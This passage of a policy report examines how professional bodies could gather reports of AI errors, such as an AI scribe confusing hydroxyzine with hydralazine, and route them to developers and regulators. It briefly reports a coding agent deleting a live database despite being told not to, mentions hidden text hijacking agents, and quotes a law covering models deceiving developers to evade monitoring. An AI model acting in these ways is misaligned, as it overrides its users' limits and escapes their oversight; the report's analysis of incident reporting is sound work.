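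### What surveys and audits add

Surveys can reach people who never send reports, such as the 415 physicians in the California study who left no comments. The same hospital system also surveyed users of several scribes, and 279 physicians answered. Some said the scribe had invented diagnoses, while others said it made fewer mistakes than they did when typing and listening at once. A form for reporting faults would have missed the second group. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend surveys and data from suppliers for harms that are too common, too diffuse or too private for individual reports.

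An audit examines a random sample of outputs, whether or not anyone has complained. If experts check 2,000 notes and find 20 with a wrong drug or dose, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. But audits are a poor way to find rare errors. If one note in 100,000 contains an error, experts would need to read about 300,000 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

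Reports can make such an audit practical by showing where to look. Suppose three doctors report that the scribe confuses hydroxyzine with hydralazine. If doctors mention hydroxyzine in 8,000 of the month's 4,000,000 consultations, and all 40 errors occur in those, the error rate in those consultations is one in 200. Checkers would then need to compare only about 600 notes with the audio or a reliable transcript to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one error.

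If an audit estimated 40 errors a month and the scheme received an average of 1.2 reports a month, about 3% of errors would be reaching the scheme. The professional body could then estimate the number of errors by multiplying later reports by about 33. It would have to repeat the audit after a major software update or a burst of publicity, since either could change the share of errors that doctors notice and report.

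## How could reports lead a developer to correct a model?

Suppose a medical college has confirmed that an AI scribe writes "hydralazine" instead of "hydroxyzine" in about one of every 200 consultations that mention hydroxyzine. The college cannot change the software itself, so it has to send the finding to a company that can, in a form the company's engineers can use. The company then has to decide that the error is worth correcting.

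### What a developer needs to reproduce the error

Engineers usually want to see a failure happen before they change anything, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a change has worked. They cannot reproduce a failure from a complaint that the scribe "got a drug wrong". The table lists what they would need if the college had recreated the error with an actor and an invented patient, and shows which details the reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues requests.

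| Detail | Example | In the template? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name of the scribe, phone app | No separate field |
| Model and version | Version number from the supplier | Required |
| Date | Day and time of the test | Yes |
| Prompt or audio | Recording of "I'll give you hydroxyzine for the itch" | No |
| Files | The invented patient's medication list | No |
| Settings | British English, standard note format | Partly |
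| Output | "Start hydralazine 25 mg" | Only as a description of what the system did |
| Correct answer | "Start hydroxyzine 25 mg" | No |
| Frequency | 2 errors in 400 recordings | No |
| Consequence | Doctors caught it; it could have lowered a patient's blood pressure | Yes, in detail |

The template is better suited to describing harm than to helping a developer reproduce a failure. Reporters must choose a type of harm, and the list has no "none" option, so a near miss would have to go under "other". They must also give the model version, which many doctors cannot see, and the template has no "unknown" box for it, although it has one for dates.

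Sidhu and colleagues expect whoever runs the system to have the inputs and outputs in its monitoring logs. That works if the company has kept the log and can find the right entry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting form with optional fields for a session identifier, steps to reproduce the problem and evidence files. With the identifier, the scribe's maker could find the consultation in its records, and the college would not have to handle the patient's words. The log would still not contain the correct answer, which has to come from someone who knows what the doctor meant.

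Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version was used, where the user was, and how the user reached the model, for instance through a website or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems in their survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. A long form helps engineers but discourages people from reporting, so a professional body could ask a doctor for a few details and have its own staff obtain the rest.

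### Finding the faulty part

An AI scribe may combine one company's speech recognition, another company's language model and its own developer's instructions on how to write a note. The transcript that passes between these parts helps to locate an error. Suppose the doctor meant "hydroxyzine" but the note contains "hydralazine". If the transcript also contains "hydralazine", either the speech recognition got the word wrong or the doctor mumbled, and someone can listen to the recording to find out which. The mistake came later if the transcript has the right drug.

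Engineers can then give the same transcript to the language model many times without the scribe's instructions. If the error persists, the base model is the likely cause, especially if other products built on it make the same error. If the error disappears, the engineers should check the instructions. An error that occurs at only one hospital may come from that hospital's settings, such as a custom drug list that lacks hydroxyzine.

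Legal research tools need a similar check to establish whether the search missed the relevant decision or the language model misstated it. A better model may not help if the search never found the decision, and a better search will not stop the model from misstating a decision it was given.

The college cannot run most of these checks, because only the scribe's maker can see the transcript and the instructions. The report should therefore go first to the maker, which can raise the problem with the base model's developer as a paying customer. If several products built on the same model share the error, the college should also write to the developer directly.

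Each company may hold a different part of the evidence. Wei and Heim describe a similar situation in aviation, citing a study of reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

Even within one company, reports can go to the wrong people. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Staff reassigned 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, compared with about 9% of those that automated monitors detected. Human reports were less often false alarms, at 6.6% compared with 11.0% for the monitors.

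In this study, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The people who reported incidents included Microsoft engineers as well as customers. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, when monitoring may be less complete.

Most of the incidents probably had little in common with a wrong drug name. Chen and colleagues classified a subset of severe incidents and found that 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. Users often reported the invalid output, but the study does not give the share of those incidents they reported. The 38.3% is therefore evidence that monitors miss many faults in AI services, but it is weak evidence of how many professional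 errors they miss.

Bad output was also hard to trace to its cause. Faulty hardware, wrong settings, errors in the code and misuse by customers could all produce it, and in some cases worn-out processors had produced gibberish. A college that blamed the model for every bad answer would therefore sometimes be wrong.

### Where developers accept reports

A doctor can report an error most quickly through the AI scribe's feedback button, if it has one, or its support desk, though support staff may treat the error as one customer's problem.

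Many developers also run security bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways to break into or abuse a system. Their staff check reports, which would suit a professional body, but the programmes mostly exclude ordinary errors. OpenAI, for example, excludes hallucinations from its security vulnerability policy and directs people with AI safety concerns to other channels.

An OpenAI programme launched in March 2026 rewards reports of safety and abuse risks that are not security vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, it covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* says the company may consider other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A recurring mix-up between two drugs might qualify,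 but a general tendency to misread court decisions probably would not, because it has no discrete fix.

Google's AI reward programme does not cover hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The company asks people to report problems with content through in-product feedback, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Anthropic has an email address for safety issues and private bounties for vulnerabilities, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A model's recommendation of a dangerous dose could count as a safety issue, but a misquoted court judgment would be harder to report through either channel.

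Smaller companies may offer fewer ways to report failures. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 8% of the companies that provide the underlying models had none. The policies mentioned hallucination seven times, six of them to exclude it from their scope.

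Some vendors excluded AI problems because they considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Others saw no effect on security, or objected that outsiders could not reproduce the problem consistently. These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty for every false statement. But a professional body can run a test hundreds of times and report how often the error occurs, which a single user seldom does. It can also explain why confusing two similar drug names matters.

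### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Software security has a long-established procedure for reports from outsiders. Someone who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately, agrees with them on a time to fix it, and publishes afterwards. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose extending this procedure to other problems with AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits.

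Cattell and colleagues argue that developers should usually judge an AI model's mistakes as a group, because users expect some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns little from one unwanted email that gets through, but an easy method of getting through every time is worth reporting. The researchers accept that a single error is worth reporting if it is serious enough.

Their definition lets developers dismiss some errors as expected. A scribe's maker could do this if the scribe's documentation warns that notes may contain wrong drug names. Cattell and colleagues propose having an independent panel settle such disputes, and extending the model's stated scope to cover common uses that the developer had not foreseen. Longpre and colleagues report that organisers tried out such a panel at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. For a dispute over a scribe, a medical college could supply panel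 members who know which errors endanger patients.

The agreed delay makes less sense for errors in professional work. Secrecy protects users from attackers who would exploit an unrepaired vulnerability, but an attacker gains little from knowing that an AI scribe confuses two drugs. Doctors who know about the error can check for it. The college should therefore warn its members immediately and delay only the full technical account to give the company time.

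In 2025, Longpre and co-authors also proposed a way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI, and they too counted more than security vulnerabilities as flaws. FLARE-AI, which builds on that work, accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. Its form has six required fields, and it can send one report to several developers, incident databases and security organisations. Currently, people reporting flaws often have to fill in a separate form for each recipient, and there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

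*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a coordination centre labels each report and companies subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3. The paper also recommends legal protection for people who test models in good faith. A professional body could use a subscription service like this instead of keeping its own list of contacts. However, FLARE-AI's delivery system is not yet fully active, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and nobody has measured whether it leads to faster corrections.

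### What the developer can change

If the scribe is confirmed to confuse two drugs, its maker could change the instructions to the language model, or compare each drug in the note with the transcript and the patient's medication list. It could also warn users, or leave the drug name blank until the doctor confirms it. The last option takes doctors a few seconds but does not require finding the cause.

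The base model's developer could retrain the model with more examples of similar drug names. Retraining could help every product that runs on the model, but it takes longer and may change other behaviour. Cattell and colleagues note that some problems call for a different model design or a narrower statement of what the model is for.

Microsoft's engineers often chose quicker remedies. Chen and colleagues found that new or corrected code resolved 7.6% of the severe incidents, while returning to an earlier version resolved 15.2%. The engineers also sometimes advised customers to change their prompts or switch to a more stable model. Returning to an earlier version would help the doctors only if the scribe had once handled the two drugs correctly.

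A hasty correction can create a new error. If the scribe's maker replaced every "hydralazine" with "hydroxyzine", the notes of patients who do take hydralazine would be wrong. The tests therefore need recordings that mention each drug.

The company also needs many test recordings. If a test with 600 recordings produced no errors, the error rate would probably have fallen below one in 200, though perhaps only slightly. The company would need about 6,000 recordings without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 2,000.

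### Tests that outlast the model

Developers may replace a model before a committee has finished discussing it. If the supplier changes the model every month and a college's experts meet every three months, their findings will often describe a version that nobody uses any more. Cattell and colleagues add that users of a hosted model cannot reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

The correct answer to a test changes much more slowly than the model. A doctor recorded saying "hydroxyzine" will still mean hydroxyzine next year. Experts therefore need to approve the recording and the correct answer only once, and a computer can then run the test on every new version. If the error returns, the developer can find out before release and already has an example to work on.

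Reports can also show what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of AI agent failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests. Every test involved an attacker, so the set didn't cover the 92 failures in the registry that happened without one. In one reported case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues are basing new tests on records like this, but the registry cannot show how well such tests prevent repeat failures.

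Tests built from reports have weaknesses. A model trained on the published recordings could pass the test and still get the drug wrong when the voice is unfamiliar, so the college should keep some recordings secret and vary the speakers. Some answers also go out of date, for example when a higher court overturns a decision. A computer can check a drug name, but a lawyer may have to judge whether a summary misstates a case.

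### If the developer does nothing

Even a well-documented report may not lead a developer to correct a model. Piao and colleagues recount that researchers reported one vulnerability to several makers of commercial language software, and most did not fix it at the time. A professional body usually has no legal power to make a company act, but it can publish its findings and influence its members' choice of software.

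Publication has worked in software security. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up repairs. Publication may put less pressure on a developer to fix ordinary errors, because no attacker is waiting to exploit them. The college would also need strong evidence, since a false accusation could damage its reputation or bring a lawsuit. It should show the developer its findings before publishing them and print any reply.

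The college can also advise members not to use the scribe for prescriptions, and suggest that practices ask for the test results before they renew a contract. This would worry a company that sells mainly to family doctors much more than the developer of a general-purpose model, few of whose users are doctors. But the scribe's maker buys its model from that developer, and may be able to switch to a competing model that passes the tests. If neither company acts, the college can take the recordings and results to a regulator.

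## How could reports reach regulators, and what could regulators do with them?

A medical college that gets no answer from an AI scribe's maker can take its evidence to a regulator, which may be able to demand the maker's data or order the product off the market. But the laws on reporting AI failures mostly require reports from the companies that make the software, and most of these laws apply only to severe events, so a doctor, lawyer or engineer who reports an error that somebody caught in time usually does so voluntarily.

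| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
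| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developer of a frontier model | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| British device rules | Manufacturer | Serious incident, including some near misses | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US device rules | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
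| US device rules | Hospital or similar facility | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authority that enforces product rules in the country where it happened. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its intended use, such as grading students or hiring. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs outside safety approval, or a safety component of such a product.

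The provider must report as soon as it finds that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or was an infringement that harmed people across several EU countries. It may send an incomplete report first. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already deals with injuries.

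Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Even if nobody has been hurt, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk when staff follow the instructions must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Several reports from staff about errors they caught could give a hospital that reason.

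Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* shows. But the European Union's 2026 amendment postponed Article 26 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so until then Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to. The European Commission's guidance could settle this, but the final version had not yet appeared this summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

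Systems already on sale when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier that replaces its model every month could soon lose the exemption if regulators count a new model as a significant design change.

Article 55, which already applies, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission has told providers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. If one model caused similar harm through a hospital's software and through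 a chatbot, different authorities could hold the two reports.

### California and New York

SB 53, the California law on frontier AI, covers much rarer events. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
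- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last part requires no harm, so the law covers one kind of near miss. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI scribe that got drug names wrong in every clinic in California probably wouldn't qualify.

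Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office must also accept reports from the public, so a professional body could use this route if its members saw such an incident. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized yearly summary.

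New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction outside the EU that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

### Medical devices

Device law covers more of the failures doctors see, because it includes some that did no harm. In Britain, according to the regulatory consultancy RegDesk, a manufacturer has two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days to report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's risks and benefits. A manufacturer might therefore have to report forty minor errors even if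 it wouldn't have to report a single one, provided it hears about them.

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* (2025), manufacturers file reports through a dedicated website and everyone else uses Yellow Card. NHS guidance says hospitals and other organisations "should" report safety concerns about devices, but it describes the manufacturer's duty as a legal requirement. Doctors have their professional duty to the GMC. The MHRA says the surveillance rules for manufacturers do not apply to devices that a healthcare organisation makes for itself, so they do not cover a hospital that builds its own AI tool.

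American hospitals must report a death connected with a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. These rules do not cover doctors' own offices, where many AI scribes are used, but doctors there may report voluntarily.

### Three errors under these rules

The AI scribe wrote hydralazine for hydroxyzine, and the doctor corrected the error before signing. Nobody was harmed, so the AI Act requires no serious-incident report, and SB 53 is irrelevant. If the scribe is only a note-taker, British device law does not apply either. If it is a medical device, the manufacturer must decide whether the wrong drug might have led to serious harm. The manufacturer could argue that a doctor's review is part of how the product works, but the MHRA's example of the glucose monitor suggests that a user's quick thinking does not remove the duty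 to report. An American manufacturer would ask whether the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. In either country, the duty has little effect if the doctor never tells the manufacturer about the error.

In the second case, a lawyer files an invented precedent, and the other side discovers it. This error did reach the court and may have cost the client money, but it triggers no AI reporting law in the EU, California or New York. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers software that helps judges research and apply the law, but not software for the lawyers who appear before them. If a judge relied on the same invented precedent after December 2027 and someone lost the right to a fair trial as a result, the provider might have to report a breach of fundamental rights within 15 days. The lawyer has to correct the record with the court, which can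 punish her but has no duty to tell the developer.

The third error is a language model's faulty calculation for a concrete beam, which a second engineer finds while checking the design. Such design software is not on the EU's list, and the beam was never built. In England, those responsible for a higher-risk building, such as a residential tower, must report structural dangers that could kill or seriously injure many people. An error that a colleague corrects at the first check is unlikely to meet that test. The engineer could report the error to CROSS, but no law would require him to.

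Only the first of the three errors might trigger a reporting duty for a company, and only if the scribe is a regulated device. The laws do not cover the kind of software involved in the other two, so lowering the threshold for harm would not make those errors reportable. Three chosen examples cannot show what share of all AI failures falls below the legal thresholds.

A professional body can make the existing reporting duties more effective by writing to the company. The deadlines generally run from the day the manufacturer or provider becomes aware of an event, and a dated letter describing the event makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know. In the EU, any person or organisation may also complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act. However, an AI system can make a mistake without its provider breaking any rule, and such a mistake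 would not be grounds for a complaint.

### What a regulator can do with a signal

Suppose the college tells the MHRA that 12 of its 40 reports on one AI scribe concern wrong drug names, and that the scribe is a medical device. The regulator's most useful first step would be to ask the manufacturer for data the college lacks: the number of notes the scribe has produced, the versions in use, the drafts doctors corrected and any earlier complaints. The regulator could use these to estimate how often the errors occur. They would also show whether the manufacturer had known of a reportable fault and failed to report it.

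If the answers were poor, the MHRA could inspect the company. It could warn doctors to check drug names in that product's output, which takes little effort and helps even before anyone has found the cause. It could also restrict the device, for instance by stopping it from drafting medication lists, or have it withdrawn. Recalling a hosted product means switching off a version, so it can happen quickly, but every practice that depends on the scribe would lose it at once.

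ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, told the National Commission that enforcement is designed for tangible device failures, but that misleading outputs, excessive trust and gradual decline in performance cause harm indirectly. It wanted performance monitoring instead of a search for "smoking gun" events. This call for stronger enforcement is notable because ABHI represents manufacturers. Its argument suggests that regulators should ask for data before they have an injury to investigate.

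Under the AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a serious incident report. It can require a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. With some exceptions, the AI Office has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. According to the European Union's amendment, the office can demand information, carry out inspections and accept binding commitments. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses to comply.

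If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these systems, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. By then a supplier may have replaced the model several times. But the office can act without waiting for a professional body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

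Neither Britain nor the United States has an equivalent of the MHRA for legal research tools, but consumer protection agencies can act on false advertising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The agency had alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether the service did so. A bar association's file of invented citations would be good evidence against a supplier that advertised its citations as always real, but of little use against one that warned customers to check everything.

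### What the UK commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. It recommended monitoring AI devices continuously for as long as they are in use, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). New models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated.

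HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists several recommendations on reporting: more regular performance reports on AI devices, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks, better information sharing, and improvements to Yellow Card. The Commission also recommended fines for manufacturers that break the law. Contracts between suppliers and healthcare providers should set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

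Regular performance reports from manufacturers could matter more to a professional body than a better Yellow Card form. If they included the number of times a product was used, a college could compare that with the number of failures its members reported. But manufacturers can count only the errors they detect, so their figures would not replace the college's reports.

The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information on any AI device, including adverse incidents. A doctor could then check whether others had run into the same fault. But without usage figures, the incident counts could mislead in the same way as those in the FDA's database.

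Most of these proposals apply to medical devices, so they would leave out the many AI scribes that only take notes. But the Commission also recommended updating the definition of a medical device, which might bring some of these scribes in. None of this is law yet. The government and the MHRA have promised a formal response, but their September announcement gave no date for it. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) asks for "easy routes to raise concerns" for patients and professionals, which a college could help provide.

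### The case for wider reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from a group of academics, makes a broader case for reporting than SB 53 reflects. It argues that even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every harmful outcome, so governments need to learn what happens after release. Reports could show that an existing agency already has the power to deal with a problem, or that nobody does, as with the invented precedent. The California report favours mandatory reporting by developers combined with voluntary reporting by users, starting with a limited set of harms and widening it as evidence comes in.

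Gailmard and colleagues draw on the experience of other industries to reach a similar design. Their title refers to risks a regulator can name but cannot measure, and to risks nobody has thought of. A reporting duty can address the first kind, because lawmakers can specify what companies must count. It is much less useful for the second, since nobody can require reports of a failure they have not imagined. Open voluntary reporting is better suited to finding unforeseen failures.

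A regulator that invites reports of every AI error may receive more than its staff can read and miss the serious ones. A professional body could screen the reports first by merging duplicates, discarding complaints about style and checking the rest.

Wei and Heim list seven choices for comparing such designs: the goal of the system, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident counts, how close to harm it must come, whether anyone enforces reporting, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The European Commission's draft guidance gives Article 73 several goals, including early warning of harmful patterns and accountability for providers. The Act's threshold suits accountability much better than early warning, because a system that collects reports only after death or serious harm can establish who was responsible, but its warnings come late. A college's scheme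 could instead collect reports of near misses from volunteers, without penalties.

### Would an enforcer frighten reporters away?

The main objection to sharing reports with regulators is that professionals will stop reporting if they think an enforcer will read what they write. Aviation reports go to NASA instead of the FAA for this reason, but nobody has tested how much such a separation would affect reporting about AI.

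Professionals should be less afraid of reporting to a regulator that has no power over them. The MHRA, for example, cannot restrict or remove a doctor's licence. But a doctor may still worry that her report will reach the GMC, her employer or a court, and a promise from the college would not control what the MHRA does with it. Lawyers have a worse problem, because the obvious official recipient is often the body that disciplines them.

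A college can avoid most of this by sending only de-identified summaries. Each summary would name the product and version, describe the error, and state how many reports the college received and how it checked them. It could include a recording made with an actor, but would not identify the doctor, practice or patient. Such summaries suit AI better than they suit many other hazards, because the regulator needs to identify the software and can usually get the rest of the evidence from the manufacturer's logs, if the manufacturer has kept them.

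With only a summary, the regulator cannot telephone the doctor, visit the practice or easily tell whether the same errors have already been reported as Yellow Cards. A random reference number on each report would help identify duplicates, and the college could pass the regulator's questions to the doctor while it still had her details. A manufacturer could also dismiss a summary as hearsay, which is another reason to send a test that anyone can repeat.

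Some dangers are too urgent for a summary. If an AI scribe is putting one patient's medicines in another's record, someone needs the name of the practice to find those patients the same day. The college should say on its form when it will identify a practice to the authorities, so that nobody learns of the exception after reporting. It should also tell doctors that a summary may not satisfy their own GMC duty to report incidents with medical devices. With the doctor's agreement, it could submit a Yellow Card for those incidents on her behalf.

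## Is a professional body the right one to hold the reports?

Before a medical college can send anything to a regulator, it has to persuade doctors to tell it about errors, and then persuade everyone else that it has treated the evidence fairly. Other organisations might do one or both better. The table compares seven possible hosts for a reporting scheme. The entries are judgements, because nobody has run the same scheme under different hosts.

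| Host | Trust of reporters | Expertise | Independence | Legal protection | Power to get action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership association | High among members, lower among other professions | Knows the daily work | Weak if it campaigns on AI | Little, except through an American patient safety organisation | Publicity and lobbying |
| Medical college or engineering institution | Fairly high | Strong on what the right answer was | Moderate; it may endorse products | As above | Guidance, training and publicity |
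| Professional regulator | Low if it also disciplines | Strong on conduct, weaker on software | Good towards developers | It can waive its own penalties, but not a lawsuit | Strong over practitioners, slight over developers |
| Independent safety organisation | High once people know it | Strong in medicine, scarce in law | Strong | Strong for HSSIB's investigations; varies elsewhere | Recommendations that others find hard to ignore |
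| Liability insurer | Mixed; a report might raise the premium | Strong on claims | Weak; it pays when its members are at fault | Some, once a lawsuit is likely | Can set conditions of cover |
| Government agency | Moderate | Strong for medical devices | Good, unless it approved or bought the product | Depends on the agency's own law | Strong within its remit |
| Public AI incident database | Open to all, but entries are public | Broad rather than professional | Strong | Little | Publicity |

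Doctors can lose trust in a professional regulator when other people use referral to it as a threat. In *GMC referral ‘must never be used as a weapon’, says regulator*, Lowden (2026) reports on the public inquiry into the case of Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering babies. Doctors who had raised concerns about her were threatened with referral to the General Medical Council (GMC), which called this "deeply concerning". Even so, a doctor who has seen colleagues threatened this way may hesitate to tell the GMC about an AI error in a note she signed.

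A regulator can ask about AI more gently, through general questions that nurses risk little by answering. *NMC seeking insight on nurses' use of AI* (Harland, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which regulates nurses, invited them to share their experiences of work, particularly the growing role of AI. The nurses' answers could show which tools cause trouble, but would seldom include the exact wording an engineer would need.

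British regulators have also begun to work together on AI. On 17 September 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the GMC and the other health and care regulators, issued a joint statement of intent with 38 regulators and registers. They committed to developing shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI by professionals (PSA, 2026), but the summary does not mention sharing AI incidents. Sharing would matter because a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist could all notice the same fault in one AI scribe, and each has a different regulator.

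Insurers have a financial reason to want fewer errors, and professionals already turn to them when something goes wrong. They could also get some idea of how widely each AI tool is used by asking practices on the renewal form which ones they use. But claims usually follow harm, often by years, and a doctor may not volunteer a near miss to the company that sets her premium. No insurer appears to collect reports of AI errors to learn from them.

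Organisations that defend doctors also argue for a position. Medical Protection, a member-owned organisation that offers doctors indemnity and legal advice, responded in September to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. It welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI failures, but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law. It wants clearer law so that doctors are not blamed for software errors. That may well be fair, but a developer could reasonably question Medical Protection's judgement that the software was at fault.

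An independent safety organisation avoids most of these conflicts, and its findings can settle arguments that a profession cannot settle alone. English GPs had long complained about "advice and guidance", a system for consulting hospital specialists. After hearing safety concerns, investigators examined the system in HSSIB's *Interim report* (2026). The report revealed patient harm and near misses, according to the BMA's *HSSIB report into advice and guidance is a 'tragic vindication'* (2026). The complaint carried more weight once a body with no stake in GPs' workload had investigated it. But HSSIB can investigate only a few subjects at a time, so it could not replace a scheme for reading hundreds of small reports.

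### The British Medical Association's portals

The BMA has twice set up a portal for doctors to report on the use of other staff in place of doctors, a practice it opposed. Neither portal was about AI, but they show what happens when a trade union gathers safety evidence.

The first portal opened in November 2023. Doctors and medical students used it to report concerns about physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who have less training than doctors (BMA, 2025). By February 2025 the BMA had a dossier, which it later said contained 600 cases. It published the testimony, called for an immediate halt to recruitment for these roles, and submitted the evidence to the Leng Review, which the government had commissioned to examine the roles.

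The review gathered its own evidence, which NHS Employers' *The Leng Review recommendations* (2025) lists as a study of the literature, a survey completed by 8,558 frontline staff, patient focus groups, interviews and visits. The campaign group Doctors' Association UK (DAUK) had sent the review reports of almost 700 incidents that doctors had witnessed. DAUK complained that the review neither analysed them nor contacted the group to discuss them. It also said it understood that the review had dismissed the BMA's dossier as "unverifiable", though this is a second-hand account from an ally of the BMA. Any organisation that submits hundreds of anonymised stories should still expect that objection, and could ask the recipient beforehand what evidence it would accept.

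In January 2026 the BMA opened a second portal, this time for reports of any form of "doctor substitution". Many of the reports concerned advanced practitioners, who are nurses and other clinicians with further training. The BMA's *Addressing growing concerns* tells doctors to report incidents through the formal routes as well, and asks them not to identify patients or colleagues in the portal. The BMA may use their reports in talks with employers, in the media and in lobbying, and does not routinely reply.

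In September the BMA published all the patient safety submissions it had received about advanced practitioners, under the title *BMA reporting portal submissions*. Its web page about the portal omits the number of submissions but includes results from a survey and a freedom of information request. The survey, held in January and February, drew 5,299 valid responses, and more than four-fifths of the doctors said that the way advanced practitioners currently work is sometimes or frequently a risk to patients. Of the 85 hospital employers that answered the request, 41 allowed advanced practitioners to cover gaps in doctors' rotas. These figures describe opinions and staffing policies, so they cannot show how often patients were harmed.

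Medical organisations disagreed about the report. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine defended advanced practitioners as a valued part of its teams (Dean, 2026, *RCEM pushes back following BMA criticism of advanced practitioners*). The college's president understood the concern about substitution but accused the BMA of threatening the respect and trust that clinical teams need. Doctors' Association UK supported the BMA's call to keep advanced practitioners off doctors' rotas.

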